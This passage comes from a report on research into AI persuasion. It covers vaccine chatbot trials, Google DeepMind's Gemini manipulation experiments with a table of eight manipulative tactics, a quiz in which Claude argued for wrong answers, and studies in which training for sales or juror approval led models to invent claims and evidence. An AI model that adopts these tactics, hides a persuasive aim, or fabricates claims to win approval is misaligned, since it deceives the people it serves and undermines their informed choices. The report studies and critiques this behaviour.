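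A health agency can publish a model's text under its own name without deceiving anyone if its staff have checked the text, because the name then correctly identifies who is responsible for it. Attributing the text to a doctor who never saw it would mislead readers about its source.

### A chatbot, a leaflet or nothing

Later trials replaced short messages with conversations, and most concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. On average, the parents put their chance of having the child vaccinated within a year at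 27 out of 100.

The researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group received no message, and the other three each spent at least three minutes with their material. One of these read their own government's text on the vaccine, which was about 600 words long. The other two talked with GPT-4o, which had been told to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for holding back. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other wrote in a conversational tone with no more than three sentences per message. The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than that of parents who received no message.

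| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

After 45 days, only the government material had a statistically significant effect. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this effect lasted and that the chatbots' effects did not. However, the usual-style chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and it trailed the government material by 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial provides no evidence that the chatbot works better than the government material, but it doesn't establish that the government material's effect lasts longer.

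The chatbot with short replies did significantly worse than the government material immediately afterwards. It wrote about 370 words per conversation, compared with about 820 for the other version. Hackenburg and colleagues found that political chatbots persuade largely by supplying information, and a chatbot limited to three sentences can supply less of it. Its tone also differed, so length may not be the whole explanation.

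About 19% of the parents assigned to a chatbot gave no answer immediately afterwards, compared with 13% of those assigned to the leaflet and 10% of those who received no message. The researchers estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each parent. If the chatbot-group parents who did not answer were harder to persuade than estimated, the chatbots' real effects were smaller than reported.

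*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial with a similar result. In October 2025, the trial recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Some talked about the vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo, some read a CDC brochure, and the rest talked with the model about something unrelated. The next table shows how the choice of comparison group changes the result in both trials.

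| Chatbot | Lead over no vaccine information (points) | Lead over official material (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, usual style | +12.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, short replies | +8.4 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention for sons | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention for daughters | +7.7 | +2.2 |

Every chatbot looks effective when the comparison group receives nothing about the vaccine, but none has a statistically significant advantage over the official material. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn’t really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the GPT-4o trial, said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*. That comparison is still useful to an agency deciding whether to provide any information at all, but an agency that already has a good leaflet needs to know what a chatbot would add.

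Chatbots may still have a small advantage that these trials could not detect. In the larger trial, GPT-4 Turbo was more likely than the brochure to produce changes of more than 30 points. The researchers looked for this only after seeing the data, so another trial should test it.

Official material may also do better in a trial than in ordinary life. Sehgal and colleagues kept parents on the page for three minutes, while a parent at home can throw a leaflet away unread. A chatbot, though, only reaches parents who choose to open it. Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier US trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot outperformed a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. The extra time could explain the result, or it could be a real advantage of the chatbot if parents would choose to spend it.

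### From intention to vaccination

Neither chatbot nor leaflet detectably increased vaccination in the GPT-4o trial. By day 45, parents reported that 82 children across all four groups had received the vaccine. The odds of vaccination were 72% higher with the usual-style chatbot than with no message, but the margin of error runs from 11% lower to more than three times as high. The trial was too small and too short to tell whether the chatbot increased vaccination. HPV vaccination may also require a doctor's appointment, so persuading a parent may not be enough to get a child vaccinated.

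Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, measured vaccination more directly in China. They randomly assigned 180 classes in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province to two groups. Parents of girls in half the classes had access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, and the other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The chatbot looked up its answers in a database of information from Chinese health authorities, and public health experts had checked the database. The results cover 2,671 parents.

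| | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% (17) | 0.1% (1) |
| Appointment booked | 5.8% (75) | 1.7% (24) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Change in share of parents willing to vaccinate (percentage points) | −3.4 | −4.1 |
| Change in knowledge score (out of 10) | +0.7 | about 0 |

Hou and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that 7.1% of the chatbot group and 1.8% of the control group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment. Most of the difference comes from bookings. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for appointments. The vaccine type most parents preferred was in short supply, with waits of six months or more, so a two-week trial cannot show how many bookings led to an injection. The percentages also leave out nearly a fifth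 of the parents, who did not complete the follow-up. If none of those parents had vaccinated or booked, the rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%.

The chatbot increased bookings without making more parents willing to vaccinate. More than 70% were willing at the start, so the chatbot may have helped them act on a decision they had already made. Parents asked about eligible ages, prices, how to book and side effects.

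The reminders may also explain some of the bookings, because the researchers sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the control group nothing. Comparing the chatbot with text messages sent on the same schedule with a link to a leaflet would show what the conversation itself contributed.

A trial in Hong Kong came closer to such a comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, recruited 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia and is free at their age. In both groups, a chatbot sent one short video a month for four months. One group's chatbot chose videos to suit how ready each person was to get vaccinated, gave those planning to do so details of nearby hospitals, and answered questions immediately.

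A year after the messages ended, 29.4% of this group had received the vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the group that got standard videos. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. This is good evidence about behaviour, but not about language models, because the chatbot matched keywords in people's questions to answers the researchers had prepared. Only 70 people asked it anything, so the videos and the practical details probably mattered more than the answers.

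Researchers can use a chemical test to check whether people who say they have quit smoking really have. In *Mobile Chat Messaging for Smoking Relapse Prevention*, Luk, Su and colleagues (2026) studied people in Hong Kong who had recently quit. Half could exchange messages with a counsellor and a chatbot for three months, and the others received eight text messages of general advice. After six months, 46% of the first group and 36% of the second were not smoking, according to Pharmacy Daily. Because the first group had both a counsellor and a chatbot, it is unclear how much of the 10-point difference, if any, came from the chatbot.

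In another smoking trial, reported in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, 129 people said they had not smoked in the past week, but tests confirmed this for only 60. Vaccine trials that rely on parents' reports could also overstate vaccination.

### True claims that leave something out

The vaccine chatbots were much more accurate than the most persuasive political ones. An AI model with web search checked all 15,559 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the larger US trial and rated 0.4%, or about 60, as medically inaccurate. In the GPT-4o trial, a clinician reviewed 50 of the chatbot's messages and found them all accurate and appropriate. The researchers drew these from evidence-rich messages, so they are weaker evidence about the accuracy and appropriateness of the rest.

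Health information is well documented and common in models' training data, which probably helps, but more specialised questions can still cause errors. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia asked a chatbot which vaccines a six-year-old needed to catch up on. Contrary to the recommendations the hospital was using, the chatbot called the flu vaccine optional and left out the Covid-19 vaccine. When the hospital asked Google's Gemini about a pregnant woman who had received a rubella vaccine by mistake, Gemini correctly advised consulting a doctor but did not mention reporting the error.

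Selective truth is a particular concern with side effects. Parents in the GPT-4o trial rated them their most important reason for not vaccinating, and 89% of the chatbot's users in China asked about safety. Suppose a mother asks whether the HPV vaccine is dangerous, and the chatbot truthfully answers that serious reactions are very rare. Teenagers also sometimes faint after an injection, which is why nurses ask them to stay seated for a while. If the chatbot leaves this out to get the mother to agree, and her daughter faints, the mother may reasonably feel misled.

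A chatbot can also mislead by being selective in how it presents accurate numbers. If a vaccine cuts the risk of an illness from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, a chatbot can say that it halves the risk or that it protects one person in 1,000. The first sounds far more impressive. A chatbot that always describes benefits the first way and side effects the second would pass a fact-check but give parents a distorted picture.

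The best evidence against deception comes from the Chinese trial, because Hou and colleagues tested what parents believed. On average, parents given the chatbot judged more of the test's ten factual statements correctly than parents without it. Four of the statements concerned common rumours about HPV or the vaccine. The test could still have missed false impressions on subjects it didn't cover.

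### Health bodies' chatbots and false health messages

Public health bodies have begun to build such systems. The World Health Organization has a chatbot called Sarah. *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) compared advice on quitting smoking from Sarah and two other chatbots with official guidelines. Staff at two local disease control centres in China helped run the HPV trial. According to the University of Maryland, its researchers are developing an HPV chatbot that will adapt to parents' concerns and ways of communicating, with $2.8 million from the US National Cancer Institute.

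A health institution's name can make a chatbot more persuasive. Leesa Lin, a researcher on the Chinese trial, told DW that parents found the chatbot trustworthy, particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. Parents who trust the institution are also less likely to check for information the chatbot leaves out.

People can use the same models to spread false health claims. Noels and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, titled *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. As the title suggests, the model's skill at clear writing helped it both to inform and to mislead. Someone who orders a false message about a vaccine intends to deceive, whereas the researchers who got the invented nasal spray had asked for accurate appeals. Akbulut and colleagues also included health in their experiments on manipulation.

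### Persuasion and informed consent

The case for persuading parents to accept the HPV vaccine is strong. Cervical cancer killed about 349,000 people in 2022, and the vaccine works best before a child becomes sexually active, so a parent who delays the decision also takes a risk. Doctors routinely recommend treatments, and few people would call this manipulation. Parents also come across false claims about vaccines, and if health bodies only list the arguments on each side, the people spreading those claims may be the only ones trying to persuade parents.

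The main objection is based on informed consent, the principle that patients should understand a treatment's important benefits, risks and alternatives before they freely agree to it. A chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination may leave out information that could put a parent off, so the parent could agree without having heard of the common side effects. This would be a problem even if the vaccine were the right choice, because the parent has a right to decide with the relevant facts.

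One reply is that consent happens later, when a doctor or nurse explains the vaccine. The Chinese trial supports this to some extent, since nearly half of the parents given the chatbot consulted a health professional. But some parents will have made up their minds by then, and a busy nurse may assume that they already know the risks. Vaccination in China also requires both the parent's and the daughter's agreement, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct contact with the daughters, which may have affected the girls' autonomy.

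Persuasion is easier to defend for a vaccine with large benefits and rare serious harms than for a screening test that helps a few people and leads others to unnecessary treatment. Two well-informed people can reasonably make different choices about such a test, so a chatbot that urges everyone to take it will be giving some of them the wrong advice.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to judge a model's influence that could be adapted to health. It compares the changes in people's views after they talk with a model to the changes seen in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. Suppose parents start with an average intention to vaccinate of 27, and a group that spends a day with doctors and balanced material reaches 60. A chatbot that raises the average to 40 moves parents in the direction that well-informed parents choose,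 but one that raises it to 90 has probably relied on something besides the facts.

This comparison covers only where people end up, and a chatbot could get them to 60 with false claims. A health body would also need to check what the chatbot told parents and what they understood. It could randomly assign parents to a chatbot that brings up the common side effects itself or one that mentions them only when asked, then ask both groups to name the vaccine's risks. If the two groups were equally willing to vaccinate, the health body would have no reason to use the less open version.

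## Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation in policy, finance and health

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published nine experiments on whether Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people. The 10,101 participants came from the United States (3,749), Britain (3,590) and India (2,762). The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity, and its effect on people's beliefs and behaviour, which they call its efficacy. Both measures are needed because a chatbot that shames people may only annoy them, and one that changes their minds may have used only sound arguments.

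### Decisions about policies, funds and supplements

In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in their own currency) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but could leave people groggy, while the other was slower but had few side effects.

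The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

- The card group read six short cards that favoured one option.
- The goal-only group talked with Gemini, which had a secret instruction to argue for one option but not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The manipulation group talked with Gemini when it had a secret goal and an instruction to use specific manipulative tactics.

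They measured efficacy as follows:

1. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They read the cards or talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges.
3. They gave their view again. People who had started on the opposite side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. People who already leaned towards the favoured option, or started at exactly 50, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance. Someone at 60 had to reach 80.
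4. They could take one action that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak with an adviser, and another that used up some of a small bonus.

This scoring is rather crude. A resident whose support for the tram rose from 49 to 51 would count as having flipped, but one whose support rose from 5 to 45 would not.

The bonus made the decisions feel real because participants could donate it to a campaign group, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards.

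| Share of participants | Cards | Goal only | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
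| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the effects seem larger. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people in the manipulation group strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. In the card group, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.8, although the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as high in the manipulation group.

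The researchers conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of this difference comes from the cards Gemini was compared with. In the manipulation group, more people strengthened their beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but Gemini looks much better in finance because the cards did so badly there. The health cards were written as focus-group reviews, which the researchers think may have made them unusually convincing. Finance remains ahead in flipped beliefs whichever comparison is used.

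When Gemini was given only a goal, it strengthened fewer people's beliefs about health than the cards did. Participants also found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions. It may also have had little to add because the supplements were fictional. The vaccine chatbots, which could draw on plenty of real evidence, did about as well as official leaflets.

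People's actions changed less than their beliefs. Talking with Gemini significantly increased petition signatures and investments, but not donations, requests for advisers or supplement trials. The investment figure appears to include everyone who staked their bonus on their final plan, even if the plan went against Gemini's advice. The increase in investments may therefore show that people became more confident in their plans, not that they followed Gemini's advice.

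The Indian results differed significantly from the American or British ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the American and British results differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action, though less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably advise developers to test models in each country where people will use them. But these comparisons pool the people who talked with Gemini and those who read cards, so they don't show that AI manipulates Indians more easily. Indian participants considered different policies and funds, and they may have been more willing to sign a petition or spend a bonus whatever they had read.

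### Eight manipulative tactics

The researchers measured propensity by counting uses of eight tactics, which they chose from El-Sayed and colleagues' work with advice from outside experts.

| Tactic | What the tram chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "If you vote no, you're abandoning neighbours who can't drive." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without a tram, the town centre will be dead in five years." |
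| Othering and maligning | "The only people against this are selfish motorists." |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | "You can't believe anything the local paper prints." |
| Doubt about one's own perception | "You only think the buses work. You're misremembering." |
| False promise | "Your house will double in value." |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone else on your street has signed." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "If you don't decide tonight, the chance is gone for ever." |

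Some of these tactics are hard to tell apart from fair arguments. If some neighbours can't drive, that is a good reason to build a tram, but people will disagree about when mentioning those neighbours becomes a guilt trip.

The list also omits several forms of deception, so a low propensity score doesn't show that a chatbot is honest. The chatbot could cite the invented university study, leave out the next town's costs and hide its sponsor without using any of the eight tactics. The list doesn't cover the selective caveats that shopping assistants attached to unsponsored books either.

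A second language model checked all of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for the eight tactics. This judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts. The researchers also tested it on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It matched human labels only 57% of the time on this set, and people disagreed with 30% of the tactics it flagged. The harder set contained no replies that were obviously free of manipulation, so the judge probably does better on ordinary conversations.

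Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with lay people was −0.05, about the level expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the tactics more consistently than lay people do. But 0.15 is very low, and Liang and colleagues' raters agreed about as poorly on whether true statements misled. Agreement may be low because the boundaries of these tactics are unclear.

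The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the goal-only group. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt. The judge's errors make the exact rates doubtful, but the errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The 8.8% is the more worrying figure for ordinary use, because a company could give its chatbot a sales target or a cause to promote without thinking about manipulation. If the tactics were spread randomly across replies, more than a third of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

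The researchers also simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. The judge flagged 22.3% of replies when Gemini had only a persuasive goal, but 1.9% when it was told to help the person decide, so the persuasive goal itself seems to make manipulative tactics more common.

### Whether more tactics changed more minds

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate as when given only a goal, but the results barely changed. The share of people who flipped was about 3 percentage points higher, and the other three measures rose by less than 2 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 6 points either way, so the tactics could still have had a modest effect.

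The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference on only three of the twelve measures across the three subjects: strengthened beliefs in the finance conversations, and strengthened and flipped beliefs in the health conversations. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics caused these differences. The goal-only version also had to avoid deception, which may have limited it in other ways.

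Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to move in the direction Gemini was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting, so the result doesn't show that these tactics backfire. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, which makes chance findings more likely.

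If propensity and efficacy don't rise and fall together, a developer can't use one to estimate the other. Training a model to stop using guilt trips might leave it just as persuasive. A large change in people's views also doesn't prove manipulation. About 91% of replies in the goal-only policy conversations contained none of the eight tactics, so ordinary arguments probably accounted for most of the persuasion. The researchers count a failed attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself, because it is meant to bypass a person's ability to reason. On that view, a developer has grounds to reduce the tactics even if they don't work.

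Neither measure captures how well Gemini hid its aim. In policy, participants rated how much they agreed that it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", and the average was 3.7 out of 5 in the goal-only group and 3.5 in the manipulation group. Many of them seem to have wrongly believed that the chatbot was balanced when it was secretly arguing for one side.

### Steering people to wrong answers in a quiz

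None of Google DeepMind's tasks had a correct answer, so the experiments could not show whether Gemini gave people false beliefs about the topic itself. The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues could test for false beliefs because its questions had correct answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) give the latest account of it in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

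In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told which. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they had argued for.

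| | Correct answers | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders did. People chose its wrong answer 46% of the time, but many would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the fall in accuracy is a better measure of how far it misled them. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

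Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so the humans may have lost partly because they wrote so little. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", and that people were more likely to go along with persuaders who used them. The researchers counted these words without checking how the persuaders used them, so this is only a clue to why Claude did better.

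Claude's advantage over the humans shrank by about 1 point with each question, mainly because of questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People went along with Claude 72.6% of the time until they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer it argued against, and 60.5% of the time after that. There was no such drop with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues think that people learned to distrust Claude, though those who spot a wrong answer may also know more to begin with. A voter who can't check a chatbot's claims would have less chance to learn to distrust it.

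The quiz gives stronger evidence of deception than most persuasion experiments, but participants knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful", a warning real deceivers rarely give. Liu and colleagues did not count manipulative tactics like the eight above, so it is unclear how much Claude relied on them.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that have the forbidden effect even if nobody intended it.

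The ban's main limit, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, is that it covers only practices that cause significant harm or are likely to. A chatbot that fills its replies with guilt trips but does no serious damage would fall outside it. One that pushed payday loans on people in financial trouble would be a more likely target. In their experiments, the researchers used a lower threshold for harm, because inflicting serious harm on participants would be unethical and because small harms to many people can add up.

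The Act also places duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess.

### Persuasion in developers' safety rules

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks it would track in its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The system, called the Preparedness Framework, rated each risk from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The new version tracked only dangers that met five criteria. One was that the harm be immediate or impossible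 to remedy, which gradual changes in public opinion do not fit well.

Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the risks it was researching for the framework.

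Manipulation came up again in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to follow the European code. The document lists harmful manipulation as a serious risk, with election interference as one example. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

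This is partly reasonable, because a test before release may poorly predict a model's influence afterwards. Gemini's results depended heavily on the subject and on what the comparison group read, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot had far less effect when it acted covertly in ordinary use than in an open conversation. But monitoring detects manipulation only after people have been exposed to it. Without tiers, OpenAI also has no stated level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) concern hacking.

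In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in its safety framework. The company had developed new tests for it that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and is likely to cause severe harm as a result. Before releasing such a model widely, Google would have to prepare a detailed safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

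Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the Gemini experiments as part of the same effort, but it is hard to infer the risk of harm on a severe scale from experiments with an imaginary $1,000 and a small bonus. Google would also be judging its own model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

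The manipulation threshold also covers only misuse by people. Google's separate rules on misaligned models focus on whether a model could escape human control. A chatbot that learned to mislead customers because its training rewarded sales would not clearly fall under either.

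## Whether training for sales and votes makes models deceive

Training a chatbot to increase sales can make it misleading, even if the company never asked for that. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and social media likes. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, short speeches from biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts always included an instruction to stay faithful to the source document.

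The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Each character read both, wrote down its thoughts and picked one.
3. The researchers kept the message that most characters preferred and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to imitate the winners, including the reasoning it had written before each one.

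This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried what they call text feedback, in which the model additionally learns to predict what each character thought of the two messages. A shopper's comment that a case looks flimsy gives the model more to learn from than the shopper's choice alone.

To measure success, the researchers had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new documents per task. Gains are measured from an even split of 50%, so a trained model that won 56% of the choices would have a gain of 6 points. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in sales and for "disinformation" in the other two tasks. The table gives the results for text feedback.

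| Task | Model | Gain over an even contest (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

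Populist language in the speeches also rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, though a slogan such as "fight for the people" doesn't necessarily deceive anyone.

### Small numbers and simulated shoppers

The increases look large as percentages because most starting rates are so low. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two checks it flagged 26 of the 1,024 pitches both before and after training, and in the other it flagged 18 before and 28 after. The whole increase comes from one check, so it could easily be noise. The evidence for a rise in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 flagged posts to 49, is much stronger.

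El and Zou's summary makes the link between success and deception look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

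False claims also can't explain most of the gain in sales. After training, Llama won about 6 more of every 100 choices, while GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 0.3 more of every 100 pitches. Most of the gain must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

GPT-4o's checks were also crude. In the election and social media tasks, it counted any number or quantity missing from the original document, whether or not it was false. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote 80. The check would catch that but miss an invented endorsement that contained no number. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 sales pitches used to test it, but 20 pitches are too few to measure its error rate when real misrepresentation is so rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged even one honest pitch in 100, it would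 raise about 10 false alarms in 1,024, more than the increase it was supposed to detect.

The simulated audience included fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience of plain demographic profiles, and the models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases.

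When 38 real people compared Llama's pitches for 49 products before and after training with text feedback, they chose the trained version 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. They were asked only which description made them more likely to buy. At the rate GPT-4o detected, one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so the test can't show whether false claims persuaded anyone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more than simulated ones and penalise fabrications.

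### Why a score for approval favours some false claims

In one of El and Zou's examples, a model wrote sales pitches for a sports watch case. The product description did not mention what the case was made of, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to its "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone.

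The training scored each pitch only by whether the audience preferred it. If invented details make a pitch more likely to win, they will be more common in the winning pitches than in the model's pitches overall. The model then learns from the winners to include such details more often, although nobody wanted it to invent anything.

Suppose a model writes pitches for a rucksack that keeps out light rain, and one pitch in ten falsely calls it waterproof. When a false pitch competes with an honest one, shoppers choose the false one 60% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, about 81 contain two honest pitches, 18 contain one of each, and 1 contains two false ones. False pitches win 10.8 of the 18 mixed pairs and the pair with no honest option, so they make up 11.8% of the winners. If *p* is the share of false pitches and *w* is their chance of beating an honest one, the share among the winners is:

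$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

The next table repeats this calculation, assuming that the model copies the winners' share exactly each time.

| Rounds of training | False pitches, if they win 60% of mixed pairs | False pitches, if they win 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 42.6% | 1.2% |

El and Zou trained for one round, which may be why most of their changes were small. The same training removes the claim when shoppers distrust it, as in the last column. Such distrust could also explain why Llama's social media posts became more accurate, though nobody has tested that. The timing of the score matters because a shopper who later discovers that the rucksack leaks has already been counted as a success, unless the company also scores returns and complaints.

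Training on real people's reactions has the same gap. AdLlama's reward model was trained only on which advertisements people clicked. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from people's changes of opinion, and it made political chatbots slightly less accurate.

### Prosecutors that invent evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran a stronger test of the same mechanism. Their models played the prosecutor in real trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence against which the researchers could check its claims. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much this probability rose. The researchers instructed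 the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points, and an 8-billion-parameter one by 37. After training, both averaged 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also became more common when the trained models tried to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of the training.

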